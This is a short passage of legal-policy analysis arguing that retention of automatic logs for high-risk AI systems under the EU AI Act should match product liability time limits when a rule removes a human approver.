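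Companies also have to keep the records long enough for injured people to use them. The EU AI Act will generally require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but product liability claims can arise up to ten years after a product goes on sale. The product liability directive requires a company to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and courts presume a product was defective if the company refuses. A company that had lawfully deleted its logs might avoid that presumption. A rule that removes a human approver should therefore require the company to keep these records for as long as an injured person can sue.
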